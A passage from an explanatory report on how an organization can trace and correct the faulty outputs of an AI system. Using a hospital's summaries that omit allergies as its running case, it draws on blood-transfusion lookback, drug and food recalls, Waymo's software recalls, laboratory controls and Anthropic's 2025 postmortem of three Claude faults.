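For the same reason, the restriction that CMS introduced in 2019 would be a bad model for AI incidents. It may be sensible to spare a clinic a large bill when 20% of its sampled claims are wrong, but finding that only 20% of the sampled summaries left out an allergy wouldn't be a good reason to ignore the unread ones.

The critics are right that a projection is a poor basis for a precise figure. ISA 530 warns that projecting errors gives a broad view of their scale but may not be enough to determine the amount a company should record. This limitation is more serious for the hospital than for Medicare, because a provider can repay an estimated sum without knowing which claims were wrong, but the hospital has to know which patients to warn. If it projects 1,800 bad summaries from a sample that contained seven, it has the names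 of only seven patients and still has to find the rest.

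## Blood transfusion lookback: tracing everyone exposed

Blood services also need names rather than an estimated total, and they find those names without sampling. When a regular donor tests positive for a virus, the service checks that donor's earlier donations and tries to reach every patient who received one. Blood services call this *lookback*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for HIV and for hepatitis C, a virus that can damage the liver for decades before it causes symptoms.

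### One donor, step by step

Suppose a woman gave blood in June 2024, December 2024, May 2025 and on November 10, 2025, and tested negative each time. On Friday, March 6, 2026, she gives blood again, and the screening test finds antibodies to hepatitis C. The federal rules, in the eCFR's *Testing Requirements for Relevant Transfusion-Transmitted Infections*, now give the blood center and the hospitals it supplies a series of deadlines:

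| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 (3 calendar days after the positive test) | Blood center | Find her earlier donations, quarantine any usable stock and tell hospitals to do the same |
| April 20 (45 days after the positive test) | Blood center | Tell hospitals the results of further tests |
| July 13 (12 weeks after hospitals get the results, here on April 20) | Hospitals | Make reasonable attempts to notify recipients or their doctors |

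Quarantine applies only to blood that is still in date. Red cells keep for about six weeks, so those from November are gone, but frozen plasma keeps for about a year and some of hers may still be in a freezer. The hospital doesn't have to send the plasma back. It only has to move it out of the stock that staff can use, as the FDA explained when it issued the rules in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Blood and Blood Components* (2007). The center must also identify the blood that is already gone, because the patients who received it may need a test.

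Meanwhile, the center runs further tests on the March donation. Under the FDA's *Further Testing of Donations that are Reactive on a Licensed Donor Screening* (2019), finding the virus's genetic material confirms the infection. If the center doesn't find any, it should run a second, different antibody test. If that test is negative, the center can treat the first result as a false alarm and release the blood. Otherwise, the center and the hospitals destroy or relabel the blood they hold, and the hospitals start contacting patients.

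The FDA had proposed at least three attempts to reach each patient. Hospitals objected to the cost, so the FDA removed the minimum but told them to keep trying until further attempts clearly wouldn't succeed. If a recipient has died, the duty to notify still applies for HIV, because a partner may also be infected, but not for hepatitis C, which rarely spreads between partners.

Lookback depends on records that connect the donor to the bag and the bag to the patient. The 2007 rule raised the minimum time for keeping them from five years to ten (or six months after the product expires, if that is later), because an infection can take many years to cause illness. The owner of an AI system similarly has to decide how long to keep its logs.

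### The window period

A newly infected donor's blood can transmit the virus before any test can detect it, during what is called the *window period*. The woman's negative result on November 10 therefore doesn't show that her November donation was safe.

Her negative test in November 2025 does show that her much older donations were safe, because it would have detected an infection she had carried for long enough, which the FDA takes to be 12 months. The search therefore goes back to November 10, 2024, 12 months before her last *negative* test, and covers the donations from December 2024, May 2025 and November 2025. It leaves out the June 2024 donation because the test 17 months later should have detected an infection she had then.

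Some test results justify a shorter search. If the March donation had contained the virus's genetic material but no antibodies, the infection would have been recent. Under the FDA's guidance *“Lookback” for Hepatitis C Virus (HCV)* (2007, updated December 2010), the center would then go back only 12 months from the March donation, which would also exclude the December 2024 donation.

Twelve months is a cautious limit. One commenter asked for three months in HIV cases, but the FDA refused because newer evidence showed that HIV could come and go in the blood for a variable time before tests detected it consistently. For hepatitis C, the FDA's cost estimates included a scenario with a 10-day window between infection and detection and a typical gap of 365 days between donations. If the donor was equally likely to catch the virus on any day between donations, her previous donation had a 10/365,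 or 2.7%, chance of falling in that window. With modern tests, most of the donations that a lookback traces are probably harmless.

Blood services that keep samples of old donations can check them directly. *The Value of Hepatitis E Screening Sensitivity* describes a German lookback for another liver virus, in which researchers individually retested earlier donations from 211 donors who had since tested positive. They found the virus in those from 48 donors. All seven previous donations made less than a week before the later positive one tested positive, as did 14 of the 16 made exactly seven days before. The donations that tested negative were made much earlier, a median of 91 days before the positive one.

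### Quarantine before confirmation

The center has to quarantine blood based on a screening result that may be wrong. One commenter wanted centers to notify hospitals only after confirming the result, which would have reduced the number of notifications. Others asked for a week to notify hospitals instead of three days. The FDA rejected both requests. A center can skip the notice only if a further test is negative within the three days.

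Quarantining blood on suspicion makes sense because it takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If the alarm is false, staff put the bag back on the shelf, but nobody can undo a transfusion. Telling a patient that they may have hepatitis C is much harder to reverse than quarantine, and the rules normally require confirmation first. An organization with a faulty AI system could likewise act on suspicion when it can easily undo the action, and wait for better evidence when it can't.

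### Why nobody samples

Tracing only a sample of suspect donations would leave most of the patients at risk unidentified, and tracing every one is manageable. The FDA estimated that returning donors gave about 11.2 million donations a year, and that about 780 of these would test positive for hepatitis C. Those 780 would lead back to about 2,400 earlier components (centers usually split a donation into parts such as red cells and plasma) and about 2,050 recipients, a small number for a whole country. In principle, the records identify each recipient.

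The harm is serious enough to justify tracing recipients. Between 5% and 20% of infected people might develop cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, over 20 to 30 years, and 1% to 5% might die of the infection's long-term effects. Doctors can also help the people who are found. In 1996, the FDA recommended quarantining earlier donations but not telling the people who had already received them, because it saw no clear public health benefit. It changed its advice in 1998, after treatment and testing had improved.

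### What the hepatitis C lookbacks found

The 2007 rule also required a one-time search of old American test records, back to 1988 or further where electronic records existed. Blood centers had already done part of this work voluntarily. For the rest, the FDA projected the results using rates from an earlier survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The projection works out roughly as follows:

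| Stage | Projected number of people |
|---|---|
| Recipients to trace | 180,600 |
| Still alive | 54,400 |
| Successfully notified | 39,500 |
| Tested | 20,200 |
| Infected | 5,600 |
| Newly diagnosed | 3,800 |

These figures are forecasts. They imply about two new diagnoses for every 100 recipients whom hospitals tried to trace. Most of the others had died, often probably from the condition that required the transfusion. The later losses were easier to prevent. About 15,000 living recipients would never receive a notice, and another 19,000 would receive one but not take a test. If these people were infected at the same rate as those who were tested, complete follow-up would have produced about 10,000 new diagnoses instead of 3,800.

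The UK started its national lookback in April 1995, three and a half years after it began routine screening of donors. The lookback in England identified 4,432 recipients of 6,687 components, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry, a public inquiry into infections from National Health Service blood. Half of those tested were infected. The rate was much higher than 2.7% because these donations were made before routine screening, when a donor could pass on the virus for years.

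Even if all 4,432 recipients had been alive and taken a test, a rate of 50% would mean only about 2,200 infections. The true number must have been well below that, since about half of all blood components go to patients who die of their underlying illness within a year. *Modelling hepatitis C infection acquired from blood transfusions in the UK* (Hayes, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that transfusions between 1970 and August 1991 gave 26,800 people chronic hepatitis C (uncertainty range 21,300 to 38,800). The comparison is rough because that figure covers the whole UK and includes people who died before 1995, but the lookback clearly found only a small part of the total.

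### Where the cases were lost

Many infected donors never came back to give blood, so they never had the positive test that starts a lookback. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Volume 5* records the reasons for not trying to trace them. Patricia Hewitt, a doctor who gave evidence on the lookback, estimated that looking for them would have meant contacting at least 200,000 people for each year before 1991.

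The late start made tracing even harder because hospital laboratories often kept records for only 10 to 12 years, and between 1991 and 1995 they destroyed records of transfusions from the early 1980s. In July 1996, the Northern Ireland service, which was following up 20 infected donors, still had 43 components to trace.

Identifying recipients didn't always mean reaching them. The lookback program sent three letters about one student who had received blood in 1991, one to his family doctor and two to different addresses for him. He was moving often, and none of the letters reached him. The program closed his file in 1996, and he didn't learn that he had hepatitis C until 2011. He had kept seeing doctors because he was ill, while the explanation was in his medical records.

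The program also gave false reassurance to people it had missed. Margaret Donnelly, who had a transfusion in October 1990, asked her doctor about the lookback. He told her she must not be infected because he had heard nothing, but she was diagnosed in 2005. The inquiry found that official information had wrongly suggested the lookback would identify everyone infected. In 2015, officials thought that about 2,200 people in England still had hepatitis C from blood or blood products without knowing it.

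The inquiry's 2024 report recommended starting with the recipient instead. According to LMC's summary for family doctors, *Infected Blood Inquiry report published*, practices should have to ask new patients whether they have ever had a transfusion, and arrange a hepatitis C test. This can work even if the donor never returned and the hospital has lost its records.

Better records solve only part of the problem. *Fulminant Transfusion-Associated Hepatitis E Virus Infection Despite Screening, England, 2016–2020* describes a lookback in which investigators retested 98 earlier platelet donations and found nine infected ones that screening had missed. They identified all 18 recipients, but three had died and they received no information about eight others. Of the seven they could follow up, two had caught the virus from the transfusion.

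### Few cases at a high cost

Critics of lookback argue that it takes a lot of work to find very few people. In 1989, British experts decided against tracing recipients in a study of possible hepatitis markers because of the "enormous effort involved and lack of cost effectiveness". Angela Robinson, medical director of England's National Blood Authority when the lookback began, later described a fear of doing extensive harm "for an undefined benefit to a small number of people". The tests sometimes gave false positives, and the treatment available in 1995 was new and often failed.

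The American figures partly support the critics. The FDA expected the rule's continuing lookback, excluding the one-time search, to add 1,330 to 1,540 attempted notifications a year and 6 to 24 new diagnoses. Each diagnosis would cost $14,400 to $51,900, depending mainly on whether 10% or 2.7% of the people tested were infected.

But that isn't a very high price for finding a serious infection that doctors can treat. For the one-time search, the FDA calculated a cost of $26,300 for each extra year of life in good health, and its lowest estimate of the value of such a year was $100,000. The Infected Blood Inquiry also argued that people had a right to know, regardless of cost. Even without a good treatment, they could have cut down on alcohol and taken care not to infect their families. The inquiry especially criticized a doctor and a legal adviser who had worried in 1989 and 1990 that informing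 patients would help them sue.

For hepatitis C, the reply seems stronger than the criticism. The criticism would be stronger if the harm were mild or if only a tiny share of the people contacted were at risk. With AI, the share at risk is often tiny.

### A model as the donor

In the case of the missing penicillin allergy, the donor is the model version or the *prompt template*, the fixed instructions that the system sends to the model with each patient's record. The donations are the summaries, and the recipients are the patients and the doctors who acted on those summaries. The hospital could quickly list every summary that came from the same version and template, as a blood center lists a donor's earlier donations.

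It could also act before it knows the cause. Withdrawing all the summaries would leave family doctors without information they need, so a better form of quarantine might be a warning on each summary to check allergies against the original record. Staff can remove the warning later if it proves unnecessary.

The comparison is weakest for notifying people, because most of a faulty model's outputs are sound. If 240 of the 240,000 summaries omit an allergy, writing to every patient would needlessly alarm 999 people for each one at risk. The hospital can instead check each stored summary from the suspect version against the patient's record, much as the German researchers retested stored blood. It should then write only to the patients whose summaries turn out to be bad.

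The 12-month rule doesn't transfer well either. It works because an infection becomes detectable within a fairly predictable time, but a rare software fault may never become easier to detect. Suppose the hospital checks 50 randomly chosen summaries every month. It needs about 300 clean summaries to rule out a fault rate of 1%, by the rule of three, so the window period is about six months. For a fault rate of 0.1%, it is about five years. The hospital doesn't know the rate when it starts investigating, so it can't assume that summaries from a year before its last clean check are safe.

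It may also be unclear what corresponds to the donor, the source of the fault. If the fault comes from badly scanned letters, several model versions may have left out the same allergies, and a search limited to one version would miss many of these omissions.

Outputs also get copied. A bag of red cells normally goes into one patient and is used up, but a doctor may paste part of a summary into a referral letter, and another AI system may use it to write the next summary. Pooled plasma, which manufacturers mix from many donors, poses a similar problem. The FDA exempts it from quarantine if it will go only into products whose manufacturing reliably removes or inactivates viruses, partly because retrieving one donor's share would be impractical. Copied text doesn't go through any such process. A missing allergy is especially hard to trace because it leaves no distinctive phrase to search for,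 so staff would have to check each affected patient's later documents.

The hospital will probably fail to trace some copies and patients. It should say publicly which summaries it couldn't check, so that patients who don't get a letter don't assume, as Donnelly's doctor did, that they are unaffected.

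## Product recalls: deciding which batches are suspect

A blood center begins a lookback knowing the source of the danger, a donor who has tested positive. A manufacturer that finds one faulty product must first work out the source of the fault, then decide which other products to recall. It usually starts with the *batch*, a quantity made in one run from the same materials under the same conditions. If one tablet is too weak, whatever weakened it probably affected others in its batch.

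The cause of a defect may also affect other batches and products. Suppose a tablet from batch 214 contains half the drug it should, and investigators blame a worn blade in a mixer. The blade had been wearing down since about batch 198, so every batch since then is suspect. A second medicine made in the same mixer is suspect too, even though nobody has complained about it. But if the cause were instead water that a worker spilled on one tray of tablets, most of batch 214 could be fine.

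Section 211.192 of the US federal drug rules, in the eCFR, requires manufacturers to investigate thoroughly when a batch fails a specification, even if the batch has already left the factory. The investigation must extend to other batches, and to other drugs, that "may have been associated with the specific failure". The manufacturer doesn't have to recall those batches unless it finds a reason to.

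That rule is sensible for AI too, because each output belongs to several batches at once. The summary with the missing allergy came from one model version, one prompt template, one ward and perhaps one document scanner. Until the hospital knows which of these caused the omission, it should check other summaries that share any of them.

### How far a recall reaches

The FDA also carries out a *health hazard evaluation* to assess whether the product has already hurt anyone, who is exposed to it, and how serious and likely the harm could be. It then assigns the recall to a class, from Class I (a reasonable probability of serious harm or death) to Class III (unlikely to cause harm).

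The *depth* of a recall is how far down the distribution chain it goes. Under the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), depth depends on the degree of hazard and on how widely the product has spread. A recall may stop at wholesalers or go all the way to consumers. The hospital could correct its own files, tell family doctors or tell patients. A misspelled ward name would justify only correcting the files, but a missing penicillin allergy probably justifies all three.

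AFDO's *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025), from an association of food and drug officials, uses the term *sub-recall* for when a company's customer passes a recall notice on to the people it supplied. The term covers only products the customer hasn't changed. A bakery that has turned a recalled ingredient into cookies has to recall the cookies, which is harder because the ingredient's batch number no longer appears on the packet. Referral letters that copy from a faulty summary are hard to trace for the same reason.

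The company then has to do an *effectiveness check*, asking the businesses that received the product whether they got the notice and acted on it. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* reproduces the federal rules' five levels for how many of these businesses to contact: all of them, some share between 10% and 100%, 10%, 2%, or none.

The lower levels of checking give weak assurance. If the hospital writes to 1,000 family doctors, a 10% check means phoning 100 of them. Even if all 100 had acted on the letter, as many as 28 of the 1,000 could have missed it, at 95% confidence. With a 2% check, the hospital phones 20 doctors, and as many as 137 could have missed the letter even if all 20 had acted on it. A fixed percentage is even weaker for small recalls. With 100 doctors, a 10% check is only 10 calls, and as many as 24 doctors could have missed the letter. When the letter is about a penicillin allergy,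 the hospital should phone everyone.

### The peanut recall of 2009

In January 2009, investigators traced an outbreak of *Salmonella* to a factory in Blakely, Georgia. The owner, the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA), sold peanut butter in bulk to places such as care homes. It also sold peanut paste to food manufacturers, which used it in cakes, crackers, cereal and ice cream, according to *FDA Update on Salmonella Typhimurium Outbreak* (2009). People had been falling ill since September. PCA announced a recall and then widened it three times in 15 days:

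| Date | What PCA recalled from Blakely | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Some peanut butter made since July 1, 2008 | *Salmonella* in an opened container |
| January 16 | More peanut butter, and some peanut paste | The outbreak strain in an unopened container |
| January 18 | Peanut butter and paste made since July 1, 2008 | Positive samples from containers and from the factory |
| January 28 | All peanuts and peanut products made since January 1, 2007 | More strains of *Salmonella* in the factory |

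The first recall announcement, by Peanut Corporation of America (PCA, 2009), covered only peanut butter. The evidence against the factory was still weak, since someone could have contaminated an opened container in a kitchen. Connecticut's health department then found the outbreak strain in an unopened container. Marler, in *Peanut Corporation of America Expands Nationwide Recall of Peanut Butter*, reprinted a company statement that samples from the factory had also tested positive. FDA's *Timeline* (2009) records that PCA had extended the recall to more of its peanut butter and paste by January 18.

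In the last expansion, announced on January 28, Peanut Corporation of America (2009) added roasted peanuts and every other product, and moved the starting date back by 18 months. The recall now covered about 25 months of production instead of six and a half. TradeArabia's *Peanut firm expands recall* (2009) quoted an FDA official who was concerned about strains unrelated to the outbreak. The definition of a defect had therefore widened too, from products that might contain the outbreak strain to products that might contain any *Salmonella*.

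According to Marler Clark's *Major Expansion Announced in Peanut Recall*, an FDA inspection report suggested that the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) had knowingly shipped products that might be contaminated. After that report, a clean test result from PCA's own files was poor evidence that an older batch was safe.

Even the January 28 boundary was too narrow. At the time, the FDA said PCA's other factories weren't involved, according to *PCA Expands Nationwide Recall of Peanut Products* from the dairy trade group IDFA. The FDA later named a PCA plant in Plainview, Texas, as another source. Food Safety News' *Meaningful Outbreak 5 PCA Peanut Butter Salmonella Outbreak* gives the final toll as at least 714 confirmed illnesses in 46 states. Other companies had to recall more than 3,900 products, with estimated losses of well over $1 billion.

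PCA based the early limits of its recall on the positive tests. The first contaminated container held peanut butter, so the company recalled peanut butter but not roasted peanuts, although both came out of the same building and nobody had shown that the roasted peanuts were clean. A hospital would make the same mistake if it found its first three missing allergies in the cardiology ward and then checked only that ward. It can leave the other wards out only after sampling them.

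### The estimated percentage

Under section 573.6 of the US federal vehicle safety rules, a car maker reporting a defect must state how many vehicles may have it and estimate what percentage actually do. It must also explain how it chose the recalled vehicles and how they differ from similar ones it left out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) receives and publishes these reports.

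Suppose a supplier's worn press cracked some brake brackets in March. The car maker sets the boundary of its recall at the 10,000 cars with brackets made that month, and estimates that 2% of those cars have a cracked bracket. It expects to find about 200, but it has to inspect all 10,000 because nobody knows which cars they are.

The percentage is much less useful when every car runs the same software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has issued several recalls of its driving system, which relies on machine learning:

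| Filed | Fault | Cars | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Update, complete before filing |
| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Update, complete before filing |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where cars drive; final fix still to come |
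| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Update, complete 12 days after filing |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving; final fix still to come |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | 1 collision | Update, complete before filing |

Waymo estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect in each of the first four recalls, from gates and chains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) to construction zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The figure is correct, since every recalled car had software that could fail in the way described, but it doesn't show how often the software failed. In the school-bus case, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations that Waymo knew of. Even if each one involved a different car,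 they covered only 0.4% of the fleet.

### A fault in every copy

A cracked bracket affects only some cars, and a mechanic can find which ones by inspecting them. Waymo's school-bus fault was in every car but appeared only in certain encounters with a stopped bus, so inspecting 300 parked cars would have revealed nothing. A far more informative test would run one car, or a simulation of it, through 300 encounters drawn at random from those the fleet has had. If the car waited correctly every time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the share of encounters in which it fails.

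Failures per encounter would be the most useful rate, but Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of encounters, so distance is a rough substitute. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Investigation* put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, so the 12 citations amount to about one per 1.5 million miles. The real failure rate was higher, because a car gets a citation only if somebody reports it. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known event, which led to no citation.

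The same mileage makes a single incident more worrying. NHTSA opened its investigation after one Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. According to CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus*, the agency thought similar incidents were highly likely. With so much driving on shared software, someone was likely to find another.

The hospital needs to work out which inputs trigger the fault, such as scanned letters, and estimate the error rate among patients whose records include them. Reporting that 100% of its summaries came from the affected software would be accurate but, like Waymo's figure, not very helpful.

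### Choosing the boundary for software

Waymo defined its school-bus recall by software release, covering versions from the August 20, 2025 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. The software already had a feature that made cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software began to misidentify Waymo's cars as blocking a school bus when they should have been waiting for it. The older feature then made them drive on. Reviewers who looked only at the new code could easily have missed the fault, because it came from the new code and the older feature together.

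On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo limited the inputs its cars would face by stopping them from driving at times and places where they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 cars because of that one event. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report with a description of the final remedy. A hospital could similarly have doctors write the summaries for patients with scanned letters while the AI keeps drafting the rest, and update its public account as it learns more.

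In other respects, Waymo's job is much easier than the hospital's. It owns all the affected cars, so it has no owners to notify, and it has no old outputs to correct, because last week's drives are over. Updating the hospital's model would still leave 240,000 old summaries in the files of doctors who may rely on them.

### Fixes that were too narrow

Waymo finished updating its cars for the school-bus recall on November 17, 2025. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after the update was supposed to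 be complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

Waymo and NHTSA used partly different definitions of the defect. Waymo's recall concerns cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then set off too early. NHTSA's investigation counted any car that passed a school bus that had its stop arm out or was preparing to load. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025), mentioned 19 documented incidents in Austin alone, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in its recall. These counts are consistent because Waymo counted only citations that it attributed to one cause.

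Defining a failure by its cause helps in deciding which software to repair, but it is a poor way to check the repair, because a car that passes a school bus for a new reason won't count as a failure. After fixing its model, the hospital should therefore count every missing allergy, whatever the cause.

Waymo's freeway trouble looks more like the peanut recall. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved its awareness of closures. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo announced a recall, and by June 29 it had installed new software throughout the driverless fleet, according to the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

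Eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo released another update on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later, three cars entered lanes marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides across the country. The November recall included Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall had left out. None of the closed-lane events behind the November recall caused a collision or injury (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). But Waymo had told regulators in July that its software was better at recognizing construction zones, so it will have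 a harder time persuading them next time.

### Starting wide or widening later

A wide first recall may cover mostly sound products, and people who receive many needless warnings may stop reading them. PCA said on January 28 that it knew of no illnesses from the products it was adding to the recall, though it had an interest in saying so. If the statement was true, recalling everything two weeks earlier might have prevented few illnesses.

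Widening a recall repeatedly causes problems of its own. A bakery that had checked its recipes for PCA's peanut paste on January 18 had to check them again for chopped peanuts ten days later. A shopper who had kept her roasted peanuts because they weren't on the first list had good reason to doubt the second list.

A simple calculation can help with the choice. Let *E* be the extra cost of starting with the wide boundary, and *L* the added cost of having to widen later, including harm in the meantime, a second round of letters and lost trust. An organization that starts narrow saves *E* if the narrow boundary is right. If it is wrong, the organization pays *E* anyway, plus *L*. If *q* is the chance that the narrow boundary is wrong, starting wide costs less on average when:

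*q* > *E* / (*E* + *L*)

Suppose the hospital needs 1,000 extra hours of staff time to check the wider set, and judges that widening later would do damage equivalent to another 3,000 hours. It should start wide if it thinks the chance that the narrow boundary is wrong is above 25%. The 3,000 is a guess, since nobody can convert lost trust into hours exactly, but the hospital can try other figures and see whether the decision changes. When the fault is serious and its cause is unknown, *q* and *L* are both likely to be high.

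The hospital can also reduce *E* by applying only the least disruptive measures to all the summaries at first. PCA could have asked its customers on January 13 to set aside everything from Blakely, then released products as tests cleared them. Similarly, the hospital can put warning labels on all 240,000 summaries on the first day, then remove them one group at a time after checking a random sample from each group.

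## Laboratory controls and the 2025 Claude faults: finding when a fault began

A medical laboratory measures patient samples in a continuous stream, without the batch numbers a factory can stamp on its products. If its sodium analyzer starts to read too high, staff have to work out which results came after the change. They can start from their *controls*, samples with known correct values that they measure at regular times. If a control reads correctly at 8 a.m. and too high at 4 p.m., the analyzer probably went wrong in between, so the patient results from those eight hours are suspect.

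American and international rules both start from this interval. Westgard (2023), in *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control*, quotes the US requirement that a laboratory evaluate every patient result since its last acceptable run. The 2012 edition of ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, required the same, according to *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*. The newer wording calls for re-examining the "relevant" patient samples, which Westgard takes to mean that laboratories don't always have to retest every sample.

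*Bracketing* means accepting patient results only if they lie between two good controls. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* describes a strict form, in which the laboratory reports nothing until the next control passes. But many laboratories now release results as soon as they have them, so when a control fails, they have to correct results that doctors have already seen. The hospital is in the same position with its 240,000 summaries.

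Staff first have to check that the alarm is real. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* recommends measuring a fresh vial of the control material, because a repeat test on the old vial will probably pass whatever caused the alarm.

 

The gap between controls can be long. In a 2021 survey reported in *Internal quality control*, 54% of laboratories ran controls once a day. Paxton (2015) reports that the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory runs them every two hours for its busiest tests. At peak times it measures more than 600 samples an hour, so more than 1,200 samples can pass between controls. Paxton also reports advice from Curtis Parvin, a specialist in laboratory statistics, to run a control just before any planned maintenance. Otherwise the maintenance may fix a fault that nobody knew about and leave no sign that earlier results were wrong. An AI owner should likewise test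 the old version of a system just before replacing it.

### What a good control can miss

Results can be wrong even when the next control is good. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* describes a laboratory whose test for the antibiotic gentamicin had shifted. The laboratory's controls showed no significant change before the manufacturer first recalled the test's reagent in May 2016.

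Since the 1990s, Parvin has worked on estimating how many patient results a fault will spoil before anyone detects it. In *Recovering From an Out-of-Control Condition*, Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams split that number into results from before and after the last good control.

A simplified calculation shows why the split matters. Suppose staff measure *N* patient samples between controls, a fault is equally likely to begin anywhere in a gap, and each control has a chance *d* of catching it. On average, *N*/2 samples follow the start of the fault before the next control. An average of 1/*d* − 1 controls then miss the fault, and each miss adds another *N* samples. The expected number of samples measured while the fault is present is therefore:

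*N*(1/*d* − 1/2)

Of these, *N*(1 − *d*/2) come after the last good control, and the rest come before it. The table uses 300 samples between controls and invented figures for three sizes of fault:

| Fault | Chance that each control catches it | Share of results it spoils | Bad results before the last good control | Bad results after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100% | 100% | 0 | 150 |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 45 | 45 |
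| Small | 10% | 2% | 51 | 6 |

Parvin and colleagues describe the same pattern. A very large fault spoils about half the results between two controls, and the laboratory can still correct them. When the fault is small, most of the spoiled results come before the last good control, and Parvin and colleagues treat those older results as final for practical purposes.

That is harder to accept for an AI system, because a small AI fault can mean a serious error in a few outputs, while a small laboratory fault usually shifts many results slightly. Suppose again that the hospital checks 50 random summaries a month. A fault in 1% of summaries would last about two months on average before a check caught it, and a fault in 0.1% would last about 20 months. If the hospital searched only the period since its last clean check, it would miss about 60% of the bad summaries in the first case and 95% in the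 second.

More frequent controls help most with large faults. In another article, Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams compare a laboratory that measures 50 samples between controls with one that measures 300. By the formula above, a large fault would spoil 25 results on average in the first and 150 in the second. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* explains that the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which publishes laboratory guidelines, recommended in 2016 that laboratories base their control plans on risk to patients.

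### Searching backward

Staff can find when the fault began by retesting stored patient samples and comparing the new results with the old ones. According to Mayo Clinic Laboratories, Nikola Baumann of the Mayo Clinic recommends starting at the failed control and working backward, but notes that there is little published guidance on how many samples to retest. Westgard describes a rule of thumb in which staff retest the last ten samples, then the ten before those, and stop when a set of ten shows no significant difference.

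Halving the interval finds the start much faster. Suppose the laboratory measured 300 samples between controls and the results went wrong from sample 120 onward. Staff retest sample 150 and find the original result was wrong, so the fault began at or before that point. They retest sample 75 and find the original result was right, so the fault began later. Each retest halves the remaining range, so nine are enough to find the start, compared with 200 when working backward in batches of ten.

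The laboratory would still have to remeasure the 181 bad samples to correct the results, so halving saves little work overall. But staff would know within nine tests which doctors to phone.

The hospital could use halving if an update had cut the model off from the allergy database. Reviewers would put the 40,000 summaries for patients with a recorded allergy in date order and check the middle one against the patient's record. They would find the first bad summary in at most 16 checks. This works only if the fault persisted once it began and shows in every later summary.

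### When a fault comes and goes

Halving fails with an intermittent fault, because a good output doesn't show that the fault hadn't started. If 16% of outputs are bad, an output from after the start will be good 84% of the time. Reviewers would then conclude that the fault began later, and would never search the earlier half, which contains the true start. The rule of ten has a similar weakness. If a fault affects 5% of results, ten in a row will be good about 60% of the time, and staff will stop too soon.

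Reviewers can check more outputs at each step. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad output, they need to check 18 if the fault affects 16% of outputs and 373 if it affects 0.8%. They would need still more to keep the risk of missing the fault at any step to 5% over the whole search. Even then, if a fault switched on in March, off in April and on again in May, repeatedly halving the search period may find only the May start.

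A list of changes to the system is usually a better guide. If the hospital changed its software on four dates, reviewers can compare random samples from before and after each date instead of searching every day in the year. But the hospital may not know about changes its supplier made.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic had to untangle several of its own changes in 2025, when three faults overlapped in the systems that run its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the details. (A *token* is a word or piece of a word, which the model writes one at a time.)

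| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing: some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5; worse from August 29 | Fix began September 4; complete by September 16, or September 18 on Amazon's service |
| Corrupted output: a misconfiguration made unlikely tokens too probable | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for Opus; September 2 for Sonnet |
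| Token selection: a compiler bug could drop the most probable token | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | September 4 for Haiku; September 12 for Opus 3; no date given for Sonnet |

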